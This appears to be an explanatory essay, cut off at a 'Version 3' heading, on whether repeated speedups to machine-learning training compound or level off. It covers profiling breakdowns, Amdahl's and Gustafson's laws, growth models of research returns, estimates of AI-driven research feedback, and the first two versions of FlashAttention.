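# Do Successive Efficiency Improvements in Machine Learning Training Compound or Saturate?

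## Where a training run's time goes

Training a large neural network means repeating one computation, the training step, many thousands of times on chips built for fast arithmetic, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). The largest runs occupy thousands of these chips for weeks or months, so engineers, and lately AI systems too, look for ways to train the same model in less chip time. They usually improve one component of the step at a time. Much of the effort goes into kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on the chip. A long series of such improvements might keep multiplying training efficiency, or efficiency might rise once and then level off. Which happens depends first on how the time of a training step divides among its components.

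*rl-triton* (Zehnder, 2026) describes a much faster kernel that had almost no effect on training time in one setup. The kernel computes how much credit each action deserves in reinforcement learning, where a model tries actions and learns from rewards. On an Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU, with 4,096 simulated environments and 128 time steps, it ran 2.8 times as fast as a well-optimized compiled version of the same computation. But a whole training update, using a network with two layers of 1,024 units, took as long as before, within noise, because the credit computation had accounted for less than 0.1% of it. Many libraries use a slower, sequential loop instead. When the kernel replaced that loop, which had taken about 2.2% of the update, the whole update became about 2% faster. With a much smaller network and more environments, the share rose to 10–15%, and the kernel made the update 1.11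 to 1.16 times as fast.

### The parts of a training step

A training step starts with data loading, in which the host computer fetches a batch of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and copies it to the GPU. The forward pass then sends the batch through the model's layers. Most of the arithmetic is multiplication of large matrices, since each layer multiplies its input by matrices of learned weights. Attention, which lets each token draw on other tokens, adds more matrix products, and the arithmetic for these grows with the square of the text's length. Many lighter operations run between the matrix products, including normalization, activation functions, and the softmax that turns scores into proportions. The forward pass ends by computing the loss, which measures the model's error. The backward pass runs through the layers in reverse and computes gradients, which give the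 direction in which each weight should change. This takes roughly twice the arithmetic of the forward pass. Finally, the optimizer updates every weight.

Training on more than one chip adds communication time. In data parallelism, each chip processes different text and the chips then exchange gradients. Tensor parallelism splits single matrix products between chips, and pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips its own block of consecutive layers. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) writes the time of one step as the sum of computation, communication and "bubbles", which are periods when a chip is idle.

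Bubbles, the periods when chips in a pipeline sit idle, can be large. The last block of a pipeline cannot start until the first piece of the batch has passed through all the earlier blocks, and the first block runs out of work before the last one finishes. *RPEG* (2026), a cost model for training reasoning models, multiplies the time for matrix products by (m + P − 1)/m, where m is the number of pieces and P the number of blocks. Eight pieces and four blocks give 11/8, so each chip idles for 27% of that phase. Faster kernels also shorten this idle time, because it is a fixed multiple of the computing time.

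Data loading can run in parallel with the GPU's work, in which case it adds no time unless it takes longer than that work. *Practical Guide to Efficient Training with PyTorch*, a textbook chapter, treats the whole training step as a pipeline of parallel stages, where the slowest stage determines the speed.

### Compute-bound and memory-bound work

A kernel has to move data between the chip's main memory and its arithmetic units, and do the arithmetic. The two overlap, so the slower one determines the least time the kernel can take. Engineers call this the roofline model. *Characterizing the Behavior of Training Mamba-based State Space Models on GPUs* (2025) lists the H100's peak speed in 16-bit precision as 989 trillion floating-point operations (FLOPs) per second, and its memory bandwidth as 3,350 gigabytes per second. The ratio is about 295 FLOPs per byte. An operation that does more arithmetic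 than this for each byte it moves is compute-bound, and one that does less is memory-bound.

Multiplying two square matrices with 8,192 rows takes 2 × 8,192³, or 1.1 trillion, FLOPs, which needs at least 1.11 milliseconds at peak speed. Reading both matrices and writing the result moves 403 megabytes, which needs only 0.12 milliseconds, so the multiplication is compute-bound. Normalizing the rows of one such matrix takes about four FLOPs per number, or roughly 4,000 times less arithmetic than the multiplication, but the chip still has to read and write 268 megabytes, which takes at least 0.08 milliseconds.

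Jaber and Jaber (2026), in *AutoKernel*, timed the matrix product and the normalization on an H100. With the standard PyTorch software, the matrix product took 1.68 milliseconds and the normalization 0.51. The normalization therefore took almost a third as long, with only a few hundredths of a percent of the arithmetic. It ran as several separate operations, each of which wrote its intermediate results to main memory for the next one to read back. Jaber and Jaber replaced them with a fused kernel, a single kernel that does the work of several and keeps the intermediate results on the chip. This cut the time to 0.096 milliseconds, making the normalization 5.3 times faster. The roofline calculation shows that it could be sped up further by a factor of at most 1.2. Their kernel for the matrix product, however, was more than three times slower than Nvidia's own library.

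Fusion helps only where memory is the bottleneck. In *KernelBench-Verified* (2026), a test of kernels written by language models, many kernels saved memory through fusion but ran no faster, because most of the harder problems were compute-bound.

### Measured breakdowns

*Data Movement Is All You Need* (Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues, 2020) gives the best-known breakdown. It profiles one layer of BERT, a 2018 language model, during training on an Nvidia V100. Matrix products made up 99.80% of the FLOPs but only 61.0% of the runtime. Normalizations, including softmax, made up 0.17% of the FLOPs and 25.5% of the runtime, and element-wise operations, such as activation functions and additions, made up 0.03% of the FLOPs and 13.5% of the runtime. These other operations took such a large share of the runtime because earlier hardware improvements had sped up only the matrix products. The V100 had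 special units for matrix products with a peak of 125 trillion FLOPs per second, about four times that of its ordinary 16-bit units, but they didn't speed up the rest of the layer.

Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, profiled the training of a 14-billion-parameter language model on Nvidia's A100. Matrix products and attention together took 64.4% of the time, memory-bound operations 16.1% and the optimizer 18.2%. Ivanov and colleagues did not count the optimizer in their profile. Without it, the newer figures are 79% for matrix products and attention and 20% for memory-bound operations, compared with 61% and 39% in 2020.

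Part of this shift comes from how time is categorized. FlashAttention, a fused attention kernel, does the softmax inside attention, so that time now counts with the matrix products. Model size probably matters too, since the work in a matrix product grows faster with layer width than the work in a normalization does. Agarwal and colleagues found that the memory-bound share fell from 16.8% in a 14-billion-parameter model to 8.9% in a 70-billion-parameter one, though they measured this during inference rather than training. The exact percentages deserve some caution because their small preprint used one batch size per profile, sorted kernels by name and had no category for communication.

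The optimizer update, at 18.2%, already runs as fast as the hardware allows. Agarwal and colleagues count 6 bytes of memory traffic for each of 14.7 billion parameters, or 88 gigabytes. At an achievable 1.5 terabytes per second, this predicts 59 milliseconds, and they measured 56, so a better kernel for the same update would not help. Six bytes are too few to cover the running averages that Adam, the usual optimizer, stores for every weight. *RPEG* budgets 18 bytes per parameter for Adam, which would take three times as long. The update takes the same time however much text the step has processed, so its share shrinks as batches grow.

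That fits the profile in *Chopper* (Kurzynski, Aga and Wu, 2025) of a training run for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on eight AMD GPUs, each of which stored and updated a share of the weights. The optimizer took very little of the time, and matrix products outside attention took about 60% of the time spent in the forward and backward passes.

Training time divides quite differently on other models and machines. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) reports on further training of the DeepSeek-V4 models on Huawei's Ascend chips. There, sparse attention, which looks up only selected tokens, took about a quarter of the kernel time outside communication, more than the ordinary and expert matrix products combined. It took this long because of irregular memory access rather than heavy arithmetic.

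On cheap hardware, communication between GPUs can be the largest part of a training step. *A 13-Hour Training Experiment on a PC Workstation* (2026), a written account of a talk by Zach Mueller of the company Lambda, describes training a 500-million-parameter model on four workstation GPUs without fast links between them. Exchanging gradients took 50% of each step, and matrix products took about 20%. Mueller made the GPUs synchronize a tenth as often, and the run fell from about 18 hours to 13.2. Earlier, on a single GPU, he had found that unlabelled waiting time took up 8–9% of each step. Tokenizing the text beforehand and making two other small fixes reduced this to below 1%. His hand-written kernels for the same model gave no visible gain.

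### Utilization

A speedup depends on the baseline. At 64 environments and 512 time steps, Zehnder's kernel was 2.7 times as fast as the compiled version and 1,464 times as fast as the sequential loop. Utilization, the share of the chip's peak arithmetic speed that a kernel reaches, doesn't depend on a choice of baseline. The matrix product that took 1.68 milliseconds, when the minimum possible was 1.11, had a utilization of 66%. The performance of memory-bound kernels is better measured against peak bandwidth.

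*AccelOpt* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calculated the peak attainable performance of each of 14 kernels on Amazon's Trainium chips, then used AI agents to raise the average from 49% to 61% of that peak. A kernel at 61% of its peak can become at most 1.6 times as fast on the same chip, and this remaining gap is its headroom.

For a whole run, the corresponding measure is model FLOPs utilization (MFU), which is the arithmetic the model needs divided by what the hardware could have done at peak speed in the same time. A common estimate of the arithmetic needed is 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. *Dion3* (2026), a paper on optimizers, gives the example of a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 32 H100s with 131,072 tokens per step. Each step would take 1.74 seconds at peak speed, but takes 4.35 seconds at an MFU of 40%, which *Dion3*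 assumes for this setting. Slow kernels, communication, idle chips and memory-bound operations all lower MFU because they take time and add little or nothing to the arithmetic that counts. Starting from an MFU of 40%, engineering can make the run at most 2.5 times as fast on the same chips at the same precision, unless the arithmetic itself changes.

### Amdahl's law

The link between a local speedup (how many times faster one component runs) and the end-to-end speedup (how many times faster the whole step becomes) is Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967. Set the time of the original step to 1, and let one component take a share p of it. If that component becomes s times faster and nothing else changes, then

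new time = (1 − p) + p/s

end-to-end speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a kernel becomes 1.5 times as fast. If it took 60% of the step, the new step time is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 of the original, and the step runs 1.25 times as fast. If it took 5%, the new step time is 0.983 of the original, and the speedup is 1.017. Jaber and Jaber use the same example to decide which kernel their agent should work on first (they print 1.03 for the smaller kernel, but the calculation above gives 1.017). The speedup from improving one component cannot exceed 1/(1 − p), where p is the component's original share of step time. This limit is 2.5 for the 60% kernel and 1.05 for the 5% kernel.

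The published results roughly match the formula. Speeding up a part that takes 2.2% of the run can make the whole run at most 1.02 times as fast, which is the speedup Zehnder measured. Ivanov and colleagues made a BERT layer 1.30 times as fast and the whole of BERT training 1.19 times as fast, consistent with the layers taking about 70% of the run. More of the speedup can be lost when a finished model is in use than during training. *FastKernels* (2026) reports kernel speedups of up to 6.6 times but end-to-end speedups of at most 1.25 times.

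Amdahl's law assumes that the times taken by the parts of a step add up and that the parts don't affect each other. Neither is quite true on real machines. Speeding up an operation that already runs in parallel with slower work saves no time. Kurzynski and colleagues also found that communication slows down the computation running alongside it. In one large matrix product, the few GPUs with almost no overlap finished 15–20% sooner than the median. The biggest loss relative to theoretical speed in their runs came from the chips lowering their clock frequency to stay within their power limits. A newer version of the software that divides the weights raised the average clock frequency by about 25% at the same power, and unchanged kernels ran faster. A profile therefore gives a good first estimate of how much time a local speedup will save, but the actual saving is occasionally much larger or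 smaller.

### Two distinctions

The gains discussed so far are systems gains, which do the same arithmetic in less time. An algorithmic gain reaches the same model quality with less arithmetic, for instance because the model learns more from each step. MFU does not reflect such a gain, and peak chip speed does not limit its size.

Reducing the number of steps can make each step slower. Muon, a recent optimizer, reshapes each update through a series of extra matrix products intended to reduce the number of steps needed. *Dion3* estimates that in the 70-billion-parameter example, the standard version of this procedure adds 0.9 seconds to the 4.35-second step, or 17% of the new total. Compared with an optimizer whose update takes no noticeable time, Muon would have to reach the same quality in at least 17% fewer steps to break even. A faster kernel for the extra products would lower that threshold,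 so a systems improvement could make the algorithmic one worthwhile.

The other distinction is between a one-time step and a steady multiplier. A one-time step raises efficiency permanently but leaves its growth rate unchanged, while a steady multiplier raises the growth rate. Suppose, for illustration, that training efficiency doubles every year and that AI systems contribute an extra factor of 1.25. If they do so only in the first year, efficiency after five years is 40 times its starting value instead of 32. If they do so every year, it is 98 times. Efficiency after the first year is 2.5 times its starting value in both cases, so even a precise measurement of a single speedup cannot distinguish them.

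## What theory predicts for a series of optimizations

Amdahl's law gives the effect of speeding up one component once. Engineers improve many components repeatedly, so the total speedup from a long series of optimizations also depends on which component they choose each time and how much faster each one can still get.

In an example training step that lasts 100 units of time, matrix products take 50 units, attention 25, memory-bound operations 15 and communication 10. The parts run one after another, and speeding up one doesn't change how long the others take.

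### Amdahl's law applied repeatedly

Suppose engineers work only on the matrix products and halve the time these take in every round. The step shrinks from 100 units to 75, then to 62.5, 56.25 and 53.1. The first round speeds it up by a factor of 1.33, but the fourth by a factor of only 1.06. The other 50 units never change, so no number of rounds can make the step twice as fast as it was at the start.

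This is the pattern people usually have in mind when they cite Amdahl's law as a reason to expect saturation. But it arises because the engineers never change their target. If they halve whichever part currently takes longest, the series looks like this:

| Round | Part halved | Matrix products | Attention | Memory-bound | Communication | Total | Gain in the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
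| Start | – | 50 | 25 | 15 | 10 | 100 | – |
| 1 | Matrix products | 25 | 25 | 15 | 10 | 75 | 1.33× |
| 2 | Matrix products | 12.5 | 25 | 15 | 10 | 62.5 | 1.20× |
| 3 | Attention | 12.5 | 12.5 | 15 | 10 | 50 | 1.25× |
| 4 | Memory-bound | 12.5 | 12.5 | 7.5 | 10 | 42.5 | 1.18× |
| 5 | Matrix products | 6.25 | 12.5 | 7.5 | 10 | 36.25 | 1.17× |

After three more rounds the step takes 21.25 units, and the eighth round still makes it 1.18 times as fast. Each round makes the step at least 1.14 times as fast, because the longest of four parts always takes at least a quarter of the time, and halving it removes at least an eighth of the total. Once the parts are about equal, every four halvings double the speed of the whole step.

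If the same step consisted of 20 equal parts, halving the time of one part would speed up the step by a factor of only 1.026, and doubling the overall speed would take 20 such halvings. Under Amdahl's law, a given speedup therefore takes more optimizations when the work is finely divided, but progress doesn't stop.

It does so only if someone can improve some parts and not others, which may well be true of AI systems. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) considers an algorithm with two necessary parts whose resource use adds up, where AI helps to improve only one. A 1% improvement in that part improves the whole by 1% times the part's share of total resource use. In the example above, the matrix products' share falls from 50% to 33% and then to 20% as their resource use is halved twice. The paper calls the result a "growth spurt", which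 stalls unless AI also starts to improve the other part.

### Floors and the limit on all systems gains

Each part of the training step has a minimum time, determined by the hardware, the work and the numerical precision, so it can't be halved forever. Suppose the minimum times are 30 units for the matrix products, 12 for attention, 5 for the memory-bound operations and 3 for communication.

The first round now shortens the matrix products only to 30 units, so the total falls to 80 instead of 75. The matrix products still take longest, but the engineers have to turn to other parts. If they always choose the largest available saving and never cut more than half of a part's time, the total goes from 80 to 67.5, 60, 55, 52.5, 50.5 and 50. The speedup per round drops from a factor of 1.25 to 1.01. A different order would change the intermediate totals, but the series would still saturate at 50,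 the sum of the floors, where training runs at twice its original speed.

A profile of the finished step would not show this. The matrix products now take 60% of the time, so Amdahl's law alone would allow a further speedup of up to 2.5 times from improving them, but no further speedup is available. Agarwal and colleagues profiled a practical example, an optimizer update that already ran at its floor. To predict the next gain, engineers need to know each part's headroom as well as its share of the time.

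Nobody knows the floor of every part of a real training run, but MFU gives an upper limit for all systems gains together. If a step needs F FLOPs and now takes time T on chips with a combined peak speed of P, it can't get shorter than F/P, so the largest possible speedup is

T / (F/P) = 1/MFU

At an MFU of 40%, the largest possible remaining speedup is 2.5 times. This limit applies to the combined gain from better kernels, less communication and shorter idle periods, because they all shorten T without changing F or P. Two successive speedups of 1.5 times would raise MFU from 40% to 90%, leaving at most a further factor of 1.11. A team that started at 40% and made its run 10% faster every quarter would reach the limit in less than two and a half years.

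The practical limit is usually lower. In the example, suppose the floors of the matrix products and attention are the times their arithmetic takes at peak speed. These two floors total 42 units, so MFU starts at 42% and the formula allows a speedup of 2.4 times. But all the floors together total 50 units, which allows a speedup of only 2 times. The other 8 units are data movement, which engineers would have to run in parallel with the arithmetic to get below 50.

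Four kinds of change can move the limit:

- **Less arithmetic.** An algorithmic gain lowers F, and the least possible training time falls in proportion.
- **New hardware.** A faster chip raises P. If a new chip doubled the speed of arithmetic and changed nothing else, the floors in the example would fall from 50 units to 29, and engineers could make the finished step up to 1.7 times as fast again.
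- **Lower precision.** Storing each number in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the data to move, and chips built for 8-bit arithmetic typically do it twice as fast. Engineers can repeat this only a few times before they run out of bits.
- **A different workload.** Larger batches, longer texts and wider layers change how much arithmetic the step needs relative to its data movement and communication.

A long series of systems gains therefore needs a supply of new chips, number formats and algorithms. Each creates some room for improvement, which kernel engineers (or AI agents) then use up.

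### Gustafson's argument

Amdahl's calculation gives the speedup for a fixed workload. In 1988 John Gustafson of Sandia National Laboratories replied that people with faster computers usually run a larger problem in the same time. He argued that the parts of a program that benefit from a faster machine tend to grow with the problem, while overheads such as start-up stay about the same. His group had enlarged its problems along with its machine, and reported speedups of more than 1,000 times on 1,024 processors.

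Let q be the share of the time that the faster part takes after the improvement, and s its local speedup. If the user enlarges that part of the problem until the program takes as long as before, the amount of work per unit of time rises by a factor of

(1 − q) + q × s

In the running example, making the matrix products twice as fast cuts the step from 100 units to 75, a speedup of 1.33. If the laboratory then enlarges the matrix products until the step takes 100 units again, they take 50 units and do work that used to take 100, so the step does 1.5 times as much work as before. If the matrix products become 16 times as fast, Gustafson's formula, which lets the work grow in this way, gives an overall speedup of 8.5, while Amdahl's, which keeps the work fixed, gives 1.88.

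AI laboratories tend to enlarge the problem. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Matrix products also make up a larger share of the work in larger models, a shift in the direction Gustafson described.

The floors still limit the speedup under Gustafson's argument. If the matrix products can shrink only from 50 units to 30, their local speedup is at most 1.67, and his formula gives at most 1.33 instead of 8.5. Running the larger workload also means training a different model. Gustafson's argument is a good reason to expect kernel speedups to stay useful as models grow, but it doesn't show that the cost of training a given model will keep falling.

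### Research effort and diminishing returns

The rounds above count improvements without counting the effort behind them. If each halving takes twice as much work as the one before, progress slows down long before any part reaches its floor. Economists commonly describe this with a growth model that Charles Jones published in 1995. Here A is training efficiency, the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given quality, and R is the research effort per unit of time:

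growth rate of A = R × A^(−β)

The exponent β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. Each time efficiency doubles, the effort needed for a further 1% gain is multiplied by 2^β, so the effort doubles if β = 1 and stays the same if β = 0.

If β = 0, the growth rate is R, so doubling the research effort doubles the growth rate for as long as the higher effort lasts.

If β is above 0 and R stays constant, solving the equation gives, after a long enough time,

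A ≈ (β × R × t)^(1/β)

Efficiency then keeps rising, but its growth rate falls towards 1/(βt), whatever the value of R. A k-fold increase in effort eventually makes efficiency k^(1/β) times what it would otherwise have been, and then stops adding to the growth rate. Doubling the effort eventually multiplies efficiency by 4 if β is 0.5, by 2 if β is 1, and by about 1.4 if β is 2.

The step can take a very long time to complete. Suppose β is 1 and a field doubles its effort after ten years of constant work. Its growth rate doubles at once. Ten years after the change, its efficiency is 1.5 times what it would have been otherwise, and this ratio reaches 1.9 only ninety years after the change. For the first decade or so, observers would have trouble telling this one-time step from a steady multiplier.

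A steady growth rate isn't enough to determine β either. If R grows exponentially, efficiency can grow at a constant rate equal to the growth rate of R divided by β. AI research has expanded quickly, so fast, steady progress is compatible with steeply diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues note that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, stable growth has required more and more research.

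The picture changes if better AI adds to the research effort. Let R be proportional to A^λ, where λ measures the strength of this feedback. Then

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β)

Growth accelerates by itself only if λ exceeds β. If the two are equal, efficiency grows exponentially, and if λ is smaller, growth slows down. But even weak feedback amplifies the effect of a one-time increase in effort from outside the loop. A k-fold increase eventually multiplies efficiency by k^(1/(β − λ)). With β at 1 and λ at 0.5, doubling that effort raises efficiency fourfold, compared with twofold without feedback.

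There is little reason to expect λ to stay constant. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) models AI's effect on a research field through the share of tasks AI performs, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks. This is close to Amdahl's law applied to research. If AI did 80% of a project's work instantly and people needed as long as before for the rest, the project would take a fifth as long. Better AI could then speed it up further only by taking over more of the tasks.

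### Estimates of the returns to software research

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, fitted a version of this growth model to several kinds of software. They estimated r, the percentage by which efficiency grows in the long run for each 1% of growth in research input. In the equation above, r would be 1/β, but they also allow for researchers duplicating each other's work, so twice the input may give less than twice the effective effort.

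Suppose AI systems did all the research, and each doubling of efficiency let a laboratory run twice as many of them. Progress would then accelerate by itself if r were above 1 and slow down if r were below 1.

Their best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. They converted 255 measurements of its playing strength between 2013 and 2024 into efficiency, meaning how much less computation a later version needs to play as well as an earlier one. As the research input they used the number of tests per day on the platform where developers try out changes. This gave an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. For four other fields they had just one average rate of progress each, and counted the authors who had published on the subject:

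| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs that test logical formulas) | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

All four central estimates are above 1, but only the SAT solver estimate has its whole interval above 1. That estimate has the weakest basis, because Erdil and colleagues inferred the two-year doubling time for SAT algorithms instead of measuring it. They relied on the usual two-year doubling time for hardware and a paper's statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

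The most serious problem is measuring research input. Counting authors leaves out the computing power they used for experiments. If that power grew faster than the number of authors, some of the progress credited to people came from computers, and the estimates of r for human effort are too high. Erdil and colleagues raise this problem. When they applied their method to productivity in the whole US economy, they could not rule out that research input had no effect.

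The result also depends on the statistical method. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4, but the full model gives 0.83 from the same data. None of these fields is language model training, either. The estimates make moderate diminishing returns plausible for software as a whole, but they don't show whether r is above or below 1 for training efficiency, let alone for a kernel close to its floor.

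### The apple-picking model

In the growth model, efficiency is a single number and research effort is interchangeable. Two researchers at METR, an organization that measures the abilities of AI systems, propose a model without these assumptions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach all the apples, while an AI agent picks quickly and cheaply but only up to a certain height.

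Let h be the share of improvements within the agents' reach, x the spending on agents and y the spending on people. Agents find the remaining improvements within their reach at rate a, and people find all remaining improvements at rate b. The share still left on the tree is

h × e^(−ax − by) + (1 − h) × e^(−by)

The first term covers the improvements that both people and agents can find, and the second covers those that only people can find. If people do nothing, the share left never falls below 1 − h, no matter how much money goes to the agents.

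Suppose, for illustration, that agents can reach 40% of the improvements. For every $1,000 spent, they find about 10% of what remains within their reach, while people find about 1% of everything that remains. With equal budgets, agents have found more improvements until each side has spent about $51,000, when people overtake them. A laboratory that can use both should start with agents and switch to people once an extra dollar would find as many improvements with either. In this example, the switch comes after $17,900 has been spent on agents, when a third of all improvements have been found. People alone would have needed $40,500 to find as many.

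Spending another $17,900 on the agents would add under 6 percentage points, compared with 33 for the first $17,900. Spending it on people instead would add almost 11. Cunningham and Shetty conclude that one agent run may be worth a week of human work on a problem, but two runs are not worth two weeks.

Once people take over again, they find 1% of the remainder per $1,000, as before. The agents have raised the level without changing the rate of human progress, so one generation of agents produces a one-time step. A more capable generation can reach a higher level, producing another step. Cunningham and Shetty expect the total to look fairly smooth in practice, because new models appear often, human discoveries create new openings for agents, and AI also helps people with their own work. A regular supply of better agents could look like a steady multiplier even though each generation levels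 off.

In a second version of the model, the improvements made so far determine the reach of the next generation. Progress then continues without people only if each increase in reach exposes enough new improvements to produce a larger increase in the following generation. If each increase were 0.8 times the one before, they would add up to five times the first, while at 1.2 times they would keep growing. The outcome depends on how densely improvements lie just above the agents' present reach, which nobody has measured.

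The model's main weakness is that Cunningham and Shetty define a low-hanging improvement as whatever an agent finds easy, so the model can describe a plateau after the fact but can't predict where one will occur. Their figures for the agents of March 2026 range from about a week to about a month of human work. The basic version also omits several things that could change the result, most of which they list themselves: researchers direct their search towards promising areas, people and agents work together, and experiments use scarce computing power.

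The central prediction has some support. Cunningham and colleagues report that agents working on a public training task found cheap gains at first, but their progress roughly levelled off at a few thousand dollars per run.

### Whether feedback is strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues also tried to estimate whether AI research already sustains its own acceleration. They multiply three quantities, and the product must exceed 1 for the acceleration to sustain itself. The first is the return to research, which plays the same role as r above. The second is how much research effort increases for a given increase in AI capabilities, and the third is how much capabilities increase for a given increase in algorithmic efficiency.

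They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Their calculation has four steps:

1. They assume that algorithmic efficiency triples every year and that research effort also triples every year. This makes the return to research equal to 1.
2. Across models, the ECI rises by 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Assuming that better algorithms work just like more compute, a tripling of efficiency adds about 7 points.
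3. For the loop to sustain itself, those 7 points must in turn triple the research effort. That requires about 15% more effort per point.
4. Anthropic's engineers estimated in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude's score had risen by 16 points since February 2025, when Cunningham and colleagues take the benefit to have been close to zero. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold increase comes to about 9% per point.

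Nine percent is less than 15%, so they conclude that feedback is probably not yet strong enough. In the growth model above, this corresponds to a λ of about 0.56 and a β of 1. Even so, with those values, doubling the research effort from outside the loop would eventually raise efficiency almost fivefold, compared with twofold without feedback.

The conclusion depends on the first assumption. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. The estimates vary partly because some cover only one stage of training and others cover all of it. At tenfold, the required increase drops from 15% per point to about 7%, which is below the 9% they calculate, so the conclusion reverses. At 1.5-fold, the required increase rises to about 42%.

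The 9% is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' fourfold estimate is very likely too high, and faster engineering doesn't speed up all of research by the same factor. Both of these suggest that the true average is lower. But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, it would be about 17% per point, which is more than the loop requires. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect per point to be increasing.

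In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The estimate is best read as evidence that the feedback is within a factor of two or three of the threshold, either above or below it.

Even if an acceleration began, it could also be brief, because λ falls and β rises as the improvable parts of training shrink or approach their floors. Cunningham and colleagues contrast kernels, which can't exceed full efficiency, with algorithms that have improved by orders of magnitude.

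Compute could set another limit. Many past algorithmic gains were much larger in big training runs than in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capabilities only as long as training compute keeps pace, so progress would stop if compute were fixed. They add that researchers may have found gains that were larger in big runs because they expected compute to grow. A laboratory or an AI system that had to work with fixed compute might look for and find different improvements.

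## Four versions of FlashAttention

In theory, improvements to a single component run out as it approaches its floor, unless the floor moves. FlashAttention, a widely used fused kernel for attention, is a good test of this because its developers rewrote it three times in four years and each time published what had limited the previous version. The computer scientist Tri Dao co-wrote all four papers.

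The model computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for every token. Attention multiplies each query by each key, which gives a table of scores with one row and one column per token. The softmax turns each row into proportions by taking the exponential of every score and dividing by the sum of the row's exponentials. A second matrix product then averages the values, weighted by these proportions. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads.

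### Version 1: less memory traffic

Before FlashAttention, standard software ran these steps as separate kernels, each of which wrote the whole table to main memory for the next to read back. A text of 8,192 tokens produces 67 million scores per head, which take up 134 megabytes in 16-bit precision. An A100 GPU has much less on-chip memory than that, with 192 kilobytes in each of the 108 multiprocessors that share its work.

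*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) splits the queries, keys and values into blocks small enough for on-chip memory, so it never builds the full table. The softmax divides by the sum of a whole row, but a block contains only part of that row. *FlashAttention* therefore uses a running softmax, a known technique that stores the largest score and the sum so far, and updates both when a new block arrives.

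Suppose a row contains the scores 1, 3 and 4, the first block holds the first two, and the exponentials use base 2. To avoid very large numbers, the kernel subtracts the largest score so far before taking exponentials. After the first block, the largest score is 3 and the sum is 2^(1−3) + 2^(3−3) = 1.25. The second block raises the largest score to 4, so the kernel multiplies the old sum by 2^(3−4), which gives 0.625, and adds 2^(4−4) = 1. Processing the whole row at once would give the same total, 1.625. The kernel corrects the partly averaged values by the same factor, so the result is exact.

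The backward pass needs the table again, and the kernel recomputes it block by block instead of storing it, which adds about 13% to attention's arithmetic. A test on an A100 used the attention of GPT-2 medium, a 2019 language model, at 1,024 tokens. Memory traffic fell from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and the time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds, so attention was 5.7 times as fast despite the extra arithmetic. In another GPT-2 benchmark the speedup was 7.6 times.

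The A100 moves 1.5 to 2 terabytes per second, so moving 4.4 gigabytes takes less than 3 of the remaining 7.3 milliseconds. Memory traffic was no longer the main limit. Dao and colleagues also saw this when they enlarged the blocks, which reduced traffic further but stopped saving time beyond a block size of 256.

The original FlashAttention paper also timed whole training runs on eight A100s. With FlashAttention, BERT-large reached its target accuracy in 17.4 minutes, 1.15 times as fast as the Nvidia implementation that held the speed record, which took 20.0 minutes. GPT-2 medium trained in 6.9 days, which was 3.0 times as fast as a popular implementation by the company Hugging Face but only 1.7 times as fast as Megatron-LM, Nvidia's more carefully optimized training software.

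### Version 2: a better division of work

In 2023, version 1 still reached only 25–40% of the A100's peak arithmetic speed, while good kernels for matrix multiplication reached 80–90%. In *FlashAttention-2*, Dao (2023) traced the difference to how version 1 divided its work.

Version 1 gave each multiprocessor one head of one text. That works well with many short texts, but long texts usually come in small batches. Dao's longest benchmark had a single text of 16,384 tokens. In the setting with 16 heads, version 1 would have occupied only 16 of the 108 multiprocessors. Version 2 also divides each text into blocks of queries, which different multiprocessors can process independently.

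Inside a multiprocessor, threads run in groups of 32 called warps. In version 1, each warp handled some of the keys and values, so the warps had to write partial results to the multiprocessor's on-chip shared memory, wait for each other and add the results up. In version 2, each warp handles some of the queries instead, so it can compute complete rows of the output in the forward pass without exchanging results with other warps.

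Dao also removed some of the arithmetic outside the matrix products. The A100 can do 312 trillion FLOPs per second in matrix products but only 19.5 trillion in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so an ordinary operation takes 16 times as long. Version 2 divides the output by the running sum once at the end, instead of after every block as version 1 did.

These changes made attention about twice as fast as in version 1 (1.7 to 3 times, depending on the setting). Utilization reached 73% in the forward pass and 63% in the backward pass. Whole training runs sped up more when the texts were longer. Models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters both trained 1.29 times as fast as with version 1 at 8,192 tokens, but only 1.04 and 1.08 times as fast, respectively, at 2,048.

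At 73%, the forward pass was close to its practical limit on the A100. Matching the best kernels for plain matrix products would have made it only 1.1 to 1.2 times faster.

### Version 3: overlapping operations

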